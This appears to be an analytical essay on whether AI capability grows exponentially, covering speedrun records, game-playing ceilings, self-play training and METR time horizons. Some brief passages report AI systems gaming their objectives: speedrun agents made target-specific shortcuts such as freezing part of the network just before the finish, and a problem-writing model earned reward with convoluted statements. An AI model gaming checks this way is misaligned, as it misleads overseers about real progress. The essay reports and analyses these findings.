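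This also explains why early gains took so little work. METR used a language model to estimate that a 1% gain took about 2 hours with an idea imported from existing research and about eight times as long with an invented one. Contestants first caught up with existing research, then had to invent more ideas themselves. One of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the records after January 2025.

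The speedrun's gains came from better methods, since the hardware stayed the same. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds that nearly all of the improvement came from needing fewer arithmetic operations. But in both chess and the speedrun, growth seems to have come mainly from outside inputs. Chess drew on decades of exponentially improving hardware, and the speedrun drew on a large stock of published research and many hours of human work. Neither shows ability at a narrow task growing exponentially through its own feedback alone.

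### What AI agents added

This could change if AI systems do the research themselves. By April 2026, four speedrun records had been credited to an AI agent alongside a human. METR judged all four to be real but fairly shallow improvements. They included changes to the low-level code and the training schedule. One agent also found that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months.

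To compare agents with people, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value than people only below this budget. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and model use, starting from the 85.6-second record of March 2026. It then reran their solutions to exclude gains due to noise.

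GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved no measurable gain. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, with an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, with a horizon of $3,300. These horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

The gains also varied in quality. The contest's maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's total speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's. Some of the other changes were shortcuts that worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before the finish. The agents also ran experiments wastefully, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs.

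Other systems have done better. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, an automated system from the company Recursive cut the training time by nearly 3%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. In a separate track, contestants try to minimise the number of training steps, and can change only the optimiser and a few related settings. The AI company Prime Intellect reports that, after about 10,000 training runs, agents in this track reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

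Human contestants later lowered that record further, but newer models have narrowed the gap. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models by how much of the distance to the human record each covered on its own. GPT-5.5 covered 8%, Opus 4.8 covered 39% and Claude Fable 5 covered 82%. METR measured its horizons on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and older models, so they probably understate what agents can now contribute.

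## Where does improvement at a single game end?

Nobody knows how short the speedrun's training time could get. Board games such as chess and Go have a definite limit, perfect play, which always reaches the best result the rules allow against any opponent. Programs have reached this limit in several smaller games but not in chess or Go, and estimates of how far they fall short involve a lot of guesswork.

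### Why a finite game has a ceiling

In a two-player game that has no luck or hidden information and always ends after a finite number of moves, every position can be labelled by working backwards from the final results. A position one move from the end is a win for the player to move if some move wins, a draw if the best available move draws, and a loss otherwise. Repeating this step eventually labels the starting position as a win for the first player, a win for the second player or a draw. Ernst Zermelo published a theorem to this effect for chess in 1913. A perfect player always moves to a position with the best available label, which guarantees at least the labelled result against any opponent.

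Elo ratings have a ceiling too, because even a weak player can play a perfect game by luck. Suppose that chess is a draw with perfect play, and that a player picks at random among three sensible moves, one of which always keeps the draw. Over 40 moves, this player holds the draw on average at least once in 3⁴⁰ games, or about 12 billion billion. Perfect play is therefore at most about 7,750 Elo points above this player, though this bound is far too loose to be an estimate.

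### Which games have people solved?

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) defines three degrees of solving a game. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of perfect play from the starting position. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves this result from that position. A strong solution gives the best play from every legal position.

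Hex has an ultra-weak solution on every board size. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy, but the argument doesn't show what it is.

Connect Four has a strong solution, and the first player wins. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) computed one for the standard board of seven columns and six rows. Even a board with one row fewer has 113 billion positions.

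Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, and Takizawa did the same for Othello in *Othello is Solved* (2023). Both games are draws if neither side makes a mistake. A program that follows either solution from the start will never lose. But a weak solution doesn't cover every position, so it may not help a player who has already made a mistake.

No game as prominent as these seems to have been solved in 2025 or 2026, but researchers have solved several smaller ones. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) worked out all 15.8 million deals of a small card game in 92 minutes, and *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) solved the single-player number puzzle 2048 on a reduced board.

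Researchers are also solving small Go boards. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) solved boards of up to 30 points under a rule that forbids repeating any earlier board position, including eleven boards that nobody had solved under any rules. Its program solved the 5-by-5 board in 16 minutes, compared with over five hours for the previous best. The full 361-point board is still far from being solved.

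The result of perfect play can depend on small details of the rules. On the 4-by-7 board, Black wins all 28 points under a simpler repetition rule but wins by only 12 under the stricter one.

### How close are chess programs to perfect play?

In unsolved games, nobody can check a program's moves against the right answers. Martin Müller of the University of Alberta concludes in his 2024 slides that in general we can't estimate how close programs are to perfect play, because openings and middle games are too complicated.

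Romein and Bal solved Awari, a version of Oware, in 2002. They found that the game's two best programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, although people had assumed these programs were almost perfect.

Ken Regan argues in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025) that chess ratings have an upper limit. Regan calls a way of playing "top-class" if it can expect to score at least 25% against every possible opponent, and thinks the best engines plausibly meet this standard, given ample time and a little randomness in their choice of moves. A 25% score corresponds to a deficit of about 190 Elo points, so if Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player could be rated more than about 200 points above it. That would put perfect play no higher than the 3,800s. Regan treats 3,500 to 4,000 as the reasonable range for the limit, and had earlier put it at 3,500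 or 3,600 in the University at Buffalo's *Truth From Zero?*.

The 25% in this calculation is a guess. Regan also tried extrapolating from the quality of human moves, but the results disagree widely. Stronger players choose the engine's preferred move more often, and extending that trend to 100% agreement gives a rating above 5,000. They also make smaller errors, and extending that trend to zero error gives 3,193 in one set of games, which is lower than the ratings of existing engines. One problem is that the engine used to judge the moves had a playing strength of only about 3,100 to 3,200, so it can't reliably judge better play.

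Friedel (2026) argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that chess ratings have a ceiling of around 4,000 because a sufficiently strong player can always hold a draw, but the article doesn't derive the number. One reader extrapolated the rising share of draws in computer chess games and got about 3,800.

### How draws compress chess ratings

A draw counts as half a win, so frequent draws bring the players' scores closer together. If the better of two engines wins three games for every one it loses, its rating lead shrinks as the share of draws grows.

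| Share of draws | Better engine's score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 191 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 89 |
| 90% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 99% | 50.25% | 2 |

Stockfish's developers report that version 19 wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses against version 18, but that its rating is at most 44 points higher. In a game pair, the engines play the same opening twice and swap colours.

Playing strength is calculated from the same scores as the Elo lead, so it shrinks too. When 99% of games are draws, the better engine in the table is only 1% stronger. Small Elo gains at the top of chess are therefore poor evidence that the engines have stopped finding better moves. Go mostly avoids this problem because White's compensation for moving second usually includes a half point, which rules out ties.

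### How close are Go programs?

Go players often measure a difference in skill by the number of handicap stones the weaker player needs for an even game. In the forum thread *Strength as error distribution*, two users in 2020 estimated that perfect play was about 3.5 and 3.8 stones stronger than KataGo. The lower estimate came from tests of how many points KataGo gains from each doubling of its search.

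The higher figure came from how much KataGo's results vary. Suppose each move loses a random number of points, with an average of m and a spread (standard deviation) that is also m. Over 150 moves, the average total loss is 150m, but its spread grows only with the square root of the number of moves, to about 12m. The average total loss is therefore about 12 times its spread. Changing White's compensation by two points shifted KataGo's estimated winning chances by about 12.5 percentage points, which implies a spread of about 4.4 points. Multiplying by 12 gives an average total loss of 53 points, or about 3.8 stones.

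This assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't, and the user advised against taking the result too seriously. KataGo has also gained hundreds of Elo points since then.

Stones don't convert into Elo at a fixed rate. Another user had Black pass on the first move, which gives up about one stone, and KataGo's estimate of Black's chances fell from 44% to 6.2%. That is a drop of 430 Elo points, but in the same user's conversion table a stone is worth only 100 to 200 points for strong amateurs. The best players make such small mistakes that a small head start usually decides the game. At 430 points or more per stone, a distance of 3.5 stones is at least 1,500 Elo points. A user in another thread, *Human level far below the optimum*, suggested that a player could even be over 1,000 Elo points from perfect play but less than one stone away.

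A match in July 2026 tested the gap between KataGo and the best human. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap. Some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that the handicap was worth about 18 points, and that Shin chose it because an even game was hopeless and three stones would have favoured him. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, enough to consider 26,000 variations, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

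Three games are little evidence, and Shin was not confident of beating KataGo consistently on these terms. KataGo's developer also warned in the 2020 thread that special training for handicap games can shift results by hundreds of Elo points, so handicap matches partly measure that training.

Still, if Shin, the best human, is about two stones below KataGo and KataGo is 3.5 stones below perfect play, Shin is five or six stones below perfect play. An old saying, which one forum user tentatively attributes to the professional Otake Hideo, was that a top player could take on God with a three-stone handicap. If that is right, KataGo has only about one stone left to gain.

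Some endgames allow an exact test. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used puzzles made up of many small, separate fights, for which a solver can compute the best move. With a short search, a strong KataGo network found a correct move in 74% of 22 difficult problems and 98% of 126 easier positions. When it played the easier positions out against the solver, it kept the win 90.8% of the time. More search improved the results at first but then made them worse, and in one problem even a deep search never found the only winning move. White wins these problems by half a point, so any mistake loses the game, which is rarely true of normal games. But the results show that KataGo makes mistakes even when most of the board is settled.

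### An exponential or the start of a sigmoid?

If growth slowed visibly on the way up, a program's past ratings could reveal the ceiling without any of these estimates. Unfortunately, the slowdown becomes visible only late. The most common sigmoid, the logistic curve, follows the equation

dx/dt = k · x · (1 − x/K)

Here x is playing strength, K is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. Far below the ceiling, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. If f is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, f₀ is its starting value and t is time, the solution is

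f / (1 − f) = f₀ / (1 − f₀) · e^(kt)

When f₀ is tiny, the right side is nearly f₀ · e^(kt), an exponential with the same starting value as the sigmoid. So when the sigmoid is at f, the exponential is at about f / (1 − f).

| Sigmoid, share of the ceiling | Exponential with the same start | Difference in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 2 |
| 10% | 11% | 18 |
| 25% | 33% | 50 |
| 50% | 100% | 120 |
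| 90% | 900% | 400 |

Badanin's error range for a rating from 1,000 games was about ±30 points. The two curves stay within 30 points of each other until the program reaches about 16% of the ceiling, when it has only 320 points left to gain. A program with 320 points left and one with 10,000 left could therefore have almost the same ratings so far. In practice it's even harder to tell them apart, because the growth rate has to be estimated from the same ratings, and a slightly low estimate can hide part of the slowdown.

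A flat curve may reflect the limit of a training method, which can be far below the limit of the game. KataGo's third run seemed to have levelled off until its developers cut the learning rate, and small Hex networks level off well short of perfect play.

### What a top rating leaves out

A rating summarises a program's results against the opponents it has met, but the standard for perfect play covers every possible opponent. Regan's weaker "top-class" standard also covers every opponent, requiring a score of at least 25% against each. KataGo scores far below 25% against the otherwise weak program that Wang and colleagues trained to beat it.

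The attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo does not detect that the ring itself is in danger, and loses it. Human experts have learned to use the attack without a computer's help. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, it also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other superhuman programs.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and new attackers beat all of them:

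- KataGo's extra training on positions typical of the attack stopped the original attacker, but a retrained one won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network.
- The researchers trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, then won 81% of its games when the defender searched 512 positions per move.
- They replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, which fell for the same trick.

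Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. Rings of this kind are rare when a program plays against a copy of itself, so the network trains on too few of them to learn how they work.

It is unclear whether the weakness remains in 2026. The May 2024 network still had it, and nobody seems to have published an attack on the newest networks. The failure of the third defence suggests that KataGo's recent switch to transformers hasn't fixed the weakness by itself.

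### Near ceilings, distant ceilings and none

Small games leave limited room for improvement. On the 9-by-9 Hex board, random and perfect play are about 2,000 Elo points apart, which is only 17 doublings of playing strength. If Regan is right, chess engines may have less than two doublings left, mainly because of draws. In Go, a remaining gap of 1,500 Elo points would allow about 12 more doublings.

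Go also left a lot of room for improvement before that point. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) counts about 40 levels of skill from human beginners to the best players, where players at each level beat those one level below in 60% of games. That range is about 2,800 Elo points, while KataGo's scale, which starts at random moves, spans about 14,000.

Some tasks have no ceiling. There is no largest prime number, so a program that looks for record primes can always find a bigger one, though each record takes more work. Hex has a ceiling on any given board, but players can always move to a larger board.

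The measure itself can also create a ceiling, as any percentage score does. Suppose a program's score on a fixed set of questions rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. The second gain is a tenth the size of the first in percentage points, but each step cuts the errors by a factor of ten. The odds of a correct answer rise from 9 to 99 to 999, which is close to exponential growth. Once the program answers every question correctly, neither scale can show further improvement, as has happened with many AI benchmarks. Harder questions make further progress measurable, but the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

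## Does learning by self-play work outside games?

AlphaGo Zero's training depended on exact rules, quick games and automatic scoring. Some tasks outside games meet these conditions, and DeepMind has used AlphaGo's method on several of them, mostly with modest gains. Language models can't easily use the method's tree search. Researchers have developed other kinds of self-play for them, but the gains have often levelled off early.

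### Tasks that resemble Go

A task is verifiable if a computer can check the result reliably and with little computation. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, lists chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming as highly verifiable. In these areas a machine can generate unlimited training data and check it almost perfectly, without waiting for people or for results from the physical world.

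Formal proof is probably the closest match to Go. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, every step of a proof must follow exact rules, and the compiler either accepts or rejects the finished proof. Algorithm design also fits well, because a computer can check whether a new algorithm gives the right answers and measure how fast it runs. Ordinary programming fits less well. Tests cover only some possible inputs, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. Tests also can't fully capture what the users wanted.

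These tasks have no opponent that improves along with the program. A theorem doesn't get harder as the program improves, so someone has to keep finding new problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

### What AlphaGo's method achieved

DeepMind turned several practical problems into games for one player. AlphaTensor searched for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). Each move in its game adds one multiplication to the procedure, and the game ends when the procedure works for all matrices of the given size, so a shorter game produces a procedure with fewer multiplications. AlphaDev built sorting routines one machine instruction at a time. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also learns the rules, set how strongly to compress each frame of a video. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean.

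| System | Task | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, 2022 | Compressing video | YouTube's existing control software | About 4% less data |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | Multiplying 4-by-4 matrices of zeros and ones (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0) | 49 multiplications, by a method from 1969 | 47 multiplications, or 4% fewer |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | Multiplying large matrices on specific chips | Commonly used algorithms | 10–20% faster |
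| AlphaDev, 2023 | Sorting | Routines in a standard C++ library | Up to 70% faster for short lists, 1.7% for lists of over 250,000 items |
| AlphaProof, 2024 | International Mathematical Olympiad | No earlier AI system had reached a medal score | Three of the five problems outside geometry |

*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) puts the gains from MuZero at about 4%, both for video and for allocating memory on chips. It gives a range of 5% to 30% for systems that adapted AlphaGo's method to a particular problem, including AlphaTensor, AlphaDev, AlphaProof and AlphaChip, which designs chip layouts. These percentages measure different things, and AlphaProof's result is hard to express as a percentage because it solved problems that earlier systems mostly couldn't.

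Later systems have gone further in some of these areas. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. Naam cites an AI-generated proof from OpenAI that resolves the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

But newer successes don't necessarily come from AlphaGo's method. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that AlphaGo was a sign that the techniques for tackling real scientific problems were ready. Dean traces less of the later work to AlphaGo. Despite their names, AlphaEvolve, the protein-structure program AlphaFold and the programming system AlphaCode don't seem to take their central ideas from AlphaGo, so their results are little evidence of how far self-play can go.

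### Why the gains look small

One reason for the difference is that the two results are measured from different starting points. AlphaGo Zero's learning curve begins with random moves, so it includes all the progress from beginner to superhuman. MuZero's 4% gain in video compression is measured against software that engineers had already refined for years, so it leaves out whatever MuZero had to learn to match that software.

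There is also less to gain when the existing solution is already well optimized. Suppose a computation takes 150 steps, of which 50 are unavoidable, and engineers have already reduced the total to 55. A perfect algorithm would now save only 9%, compared with 67% before the engineers started. Many of these tasks do have such a minimum. Sorting three numbers, for example, takes some minimum number of instructions, and once a program has found a routine of that length, further training can't shorten it.

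The gap between AlphaGo's thousands of Elo points and MuZero's 4% also exaggerates the difference between games and practical tasks, because the two results are on different scales. Elo measures how reliably one player beats another, so a small advantage in quality can produce a huge lead. Suppose a new compression program makes video files 4% smaller on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between videos. If the smaller file wins each comparison, the new program wins about 98% of them, which is a lead of roughly 650 Elo points.

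Dean's figures also can't show whether progress was exponential, since each compares one system with one baseline. If each year's new system cut file sizes by another 4%, progress would be exponential, and file sizes would halve about every 17 years. The results so far look more like single steps. To measure a growth rate, researchers would have to apply successive versions of the method to the same task, as DeepMind did with Go.

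### Why tree search suits language models badly

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so in principle a program could search through possible continuations as AlphaGo searches through moves. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this for its reasoning model R1 but couldn't get it to work. Eric Jang discusses two obstacles in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview.

The first difficulty is breadth. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while the number of possible next thoughts in an argument is practically unlimited. AlphaGo Zero's search relies on returning to promising moves and counting its visits to each. Jang points out that a language model will rarely produce the same thought twice. If 1,600 simulations produce 1,600 different thoughts, each has one visit, and the counts can't be used to pick the best. Searching over single tokens would make repeats possible, but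 Jang suspects that the search would then favour obvious continuations that don't solve the problem.

The second obstacle is depth. AlphaGo can stop looking ahead after a few moves because its network estimates who will win from there. It is much harder to train a network to predict whether half a proof or half a program will lead to a correct result. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues found that models' accuracy on school maths problems and a number puzzle fell as AlphaZero-style search got longer. They propose a different rule for choosing which branches to explore.

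Jang doesn't rule out a return to search, and thinks it suits mathematics better than, say, a business negotiation. AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in the formal language Lean, supports this view. After each step, Lean returns an exact list of what remains to be proved, which the search can use much like a board position.

A language model trained without search usually learns from complete answers. It writes several solutions to a problem, a checker marks each as right or wrong, and training makes the correct ones more likely. As in Go without search, the mark doesn't show which of perhaps 100,000 tokens led to the right answer.

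Jang ran into a similar problem by accident when, for some weeks, a bug made the Go program learn only from the winner's moves. The program improved until it won about half its games against KataGo, then stopped improving. In a hundred games between equal players, a better move might decide only one, so the training data would contain one useful example among some 30,000 moves. Jang notes that such training can still work with millions of games, particularly if the program can filter out the uninformative moves.

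### How learning from checked answers levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured what happens as this kind of training continues. They used over 400,000 hours of GPU time, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 maths problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems for testing, and found that the share of correct answers on these followed a sigmoid:

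R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the initial rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, a run has made 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times.

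The equation has a close relative in the scaling laws for games. Rearranged, it becomes

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C/C_mid)^B

The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come, and it follows a power law in compute, as the odds of winning did in Hex. But a Hex program's odds against a fixed weaker opponent can keep growing for a long time, while a language model's success rate can't exceed A, which may be well below 100%.

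To test the curve, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely. Their best recipe had a ceiling of 61%, with an error margin of about two percentage points.

The ceiling depended on how the model was trained. Calculating the last layer with higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Larger batches of problems, longer answers and a different loss function also raised it. Several other popular techniques mainly helped the model approach the same ceiling faster. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it outperformed the smaller model while using a sixth of the training compute.

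A year later, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, partly confirmed this picture. They derived mathematically why a sigmoid can describe such training, but showed that a straight line against the logarithm of compute can also be a good approximation. A straight line implies no plateau within the range it covers, so a run that hasn't slowed yet gives little information about its ceiling. Their fits predicted later results better for some kinds of problem than others. In maths, the predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, which is as far as Khatri and colleagues extrapolated their longest run.

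Cheng and colleagues also found that after training on maths, a model was usually more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but often less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training had made the model favour strategies that usually worked and neglect rarer ones that some problems needed. In one comparison, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7.

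On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised success on the first attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's answers also used a strategy that was absent from the original model's answers to the same question. The researchers had only 16 of the original model's answers per question, so it may already have been able to use some of these strategies.

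### Models that set their own problems

Khatri and colleagues trained models on the same problems many times, so the models might have run out of things to learn from them. A model that writes new problems for itself could avoid this and get some of what an opponent provides in Go.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model plays two roles. As the proposer it writes small programming problems, and as the solver it tries to answer them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the other two. Python runs the program to check that the problem is valid and that the answer is correct.

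The proposer's reward is 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875. This rewards problems at the edge of the solver's ability. Trained without any problems written by people, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 percentage points on tests of maths and programming.

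R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues presented in 2025, works without a program to check the answers. One copy of the model writes problems in ordinary language and another solves them. According to *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026), R-Zero keeps a problem only if the solver's success rate on it falls within a fixed band. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) notes that the model generates the answers as well as the questions. As the questions get harder, more of these answers are likely to be wrong, and the solver is then trained on wrong answers. The same paper's remedy is to give the problem writer a few examples from people.

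*SPIRAL* (2025) trains a language model by having it play competitive games against itself, so the games get harder as the model improves. Any gain in mathematics then has to transfer from the games.

Improvement in systems like these often stops after a few rounds. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions with a search engine, made gains through its second round, but later rounds had mixed effects depending on model size. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that in R-Zero-style training, the problems stop becoming more diverse early on, around the time the solver stops improving. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes problem-writing models that change the wording but repeat the same underlying patterns, so the problems may still look varied.

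One exception is *MM-Zero* (2026), which trained a model that handles both images and text. The model's average score on visual maths problems rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds, and it was still improving after five. Rounds also differ in length between systems, so a system that continues to round five hasn't necessarily trained for longer than one that stops at round two.

### A self-play run of 200 rounds

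In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) investigated why these systems stall and ran a modified one for much longer. They started with 3,323 maths problems in Lean and a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write proofs. For each unsolved problem, one copy of the model wrote an easier related problem and another tried to prove both. A third copy, the guide, scored the new problem for relevance and clarity. The problem writer's reward was the guide's score multiplied by a difficulty reward much like the one in Absolute Zero.

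The modified system passed the estimated ceiling of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own estimated ceiling was 7% higher. By round 200 it had solved more of the problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters solved with four attempts at each. Self-play eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, though it ran for about twice as many attempts.

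The team then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

- Without the guide, the problem writer learned to earn rewards with long, convoluted statements. Over 80% of its problems asked for a proof that at least one of several claims was true, compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems. The solver had more problems to learn from but solved fewer of the original ones, and its estimated ceiling fell from 67.1% to 65.5%.
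- Without the guide or any link to the unsolved problems, self-play was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.
- When the researchers stopped training the problem writer, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it could write. AlphaProof uses a fixed problem writer of this sort when it trains on variants of a hard problem.

The guide's effect on the ceiling is small, at 1.6 percentage points. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because the estimate shifted by about 1.1% when the researchers removed some of the data. The change in the problems is much clearer, and it plausibly explains why other systems plateaued early.

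### Better methods or better problems?

These plateaus could come from weaknesses in current training methods. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling by nine percentage points by changing the numerical precision, without adding any problems. Bailey and colleagues found that one popular training objective made the solver's answers nearly identical across attempts. The solver then got each problem right either every time or never, which left the problem writer with no reward to learn from. If such faults cause the plateaus, developers could keep raising the ceiling by fixing them. But a well-tuned system may have fewer faults left to fix. After Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices, undoing any one of them hardly changed the ceiling.

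The alternative is that the models run out of useful new problems. Bailey and colleagues' experiments support this quite directly, because they changed only the supply of problems and not the solver's training objective. Adding good problems raised the solver's ceiling, while adding many irrelevant ones did not. A large supply of problems is therefore not enough unless they teach the solver something it needs for the problems it can't yet solve.

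I think both explanations are partly right. They overlap because a model can get better at writing useful problems, a skill that self-play in Go doesn't need. In mathematics, a problem can be new, difficult and correctly checked and still teach the model nothing useful. Bailey and colleagues expect that for the hardest problems, the guide would also have to learn which problems are useful.

The experiments also provide little evidence about where the largest commercial systems will level off, because most of the experiments kept model size fixed. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. If B is 2 and the ceiling stays the same, a tenfold increase in compute takes a run from half of its total gain to 99%, and another tenfold increase adds less than 1%. Compute can therefore keep growing exponentially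 without much further improvement, unless larger models, better methods or new problems raise the ceiling.

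## Do measurements of other task categories show exponential growth?

A success rate can't rise above 100%, and most tasks outside games have no opponents to base an Elo rating on. Since 2025, researchers have therefore often measured AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the system has a stated probability of completing it. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially in nearly every category tested so far, usually doubling every few months. They are much shorter for real research work inside AI companies, and their growth rate there is less clear.

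### How to compute a time horizon

METR, which also studied the labour behind the NanoGPT speedrun, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one and four hours give a length of two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

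METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

P is the agent's chance of completing a task of length t, and β describes how strongly success depends on length. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the exponent is zero and P is one half. The average β for METR's tasks is about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a horizon of two hours would have these chances:

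| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. With a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 24 minutes for this agent.

These are averages over many tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the AI works, which is usually several times shorter than the time a person needs.

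### What a doubling means

The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the task replacing the opponent and the logarithm of the task's length replacing the opponent's rating. When an agent's horizon doubles, its odds of completing any given task are multiplied by about 1.8, much as a player's odds against any given opponent double when the player's strength doubles.

Unlike an Elo rating, the time horizon has a true zero, which corresponds to a task that takes no time. Going from one hour to two is therefore a doubling whether we count in seconds or days, so it makes sense to say that a horizon grows exponentially.

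It is less clear that an agent with twice the horizon is twice as capable. In *General capability*, the forum post sceptical of Elo, Lewis (2026) argues that every available measure of AI is related to ability but not identical to it. A model with a higher score is probably better, but we can't tell from the score how many times better it is.

A small improvement in accuracy can double an agent's time horizon, the length of task it has an even chance of completing. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.9%, nearly 700. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so in this model the horizon grows exponentially if the error rate falls by a constant percentage each month.

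The example may be fairly realistic. In a 2025 post on the original paper, METR writes that agents often seem to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with any single step. The researcher Toby Ord points out that a constant risk of failure per step would give a slightly different curve from METR's. With a 50% horizon of two hours, the 80% horizon would be 39 minutes, compared with 24 minutes on METR's curve.

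A longer horizon is still useful because it lets people delegate longer pieces of work. The claim that the horizon grows exponentially is therefore meaningful as a claim about tasks, but it does not give the growth rate of intelligence.

### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

METR's original tasks all came from software and research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and, separately, to data on Tesla's driving system, to see whether other categories followed the same trend.

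| Category | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition maths and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No reliable estimate | No reliable estimate |

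Computer-use agents had horizons of only a minute or two, about two years behind those in maths and software, but their horizons were growing at about the same rate. Part of the problem was inaccurate clicking, which accounted for 75% of the failures examined on one of the benchmarks.

METR found no category where growth was clearly slower than exponential. In some of them it may have been slightly faster.

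These estimates are much rougher than those for METR's own tasks. Many benchmarks have only an overall published score for each model, so METR assumed a β of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the true β is much higher, so this method overestimates the horizons of the best models.

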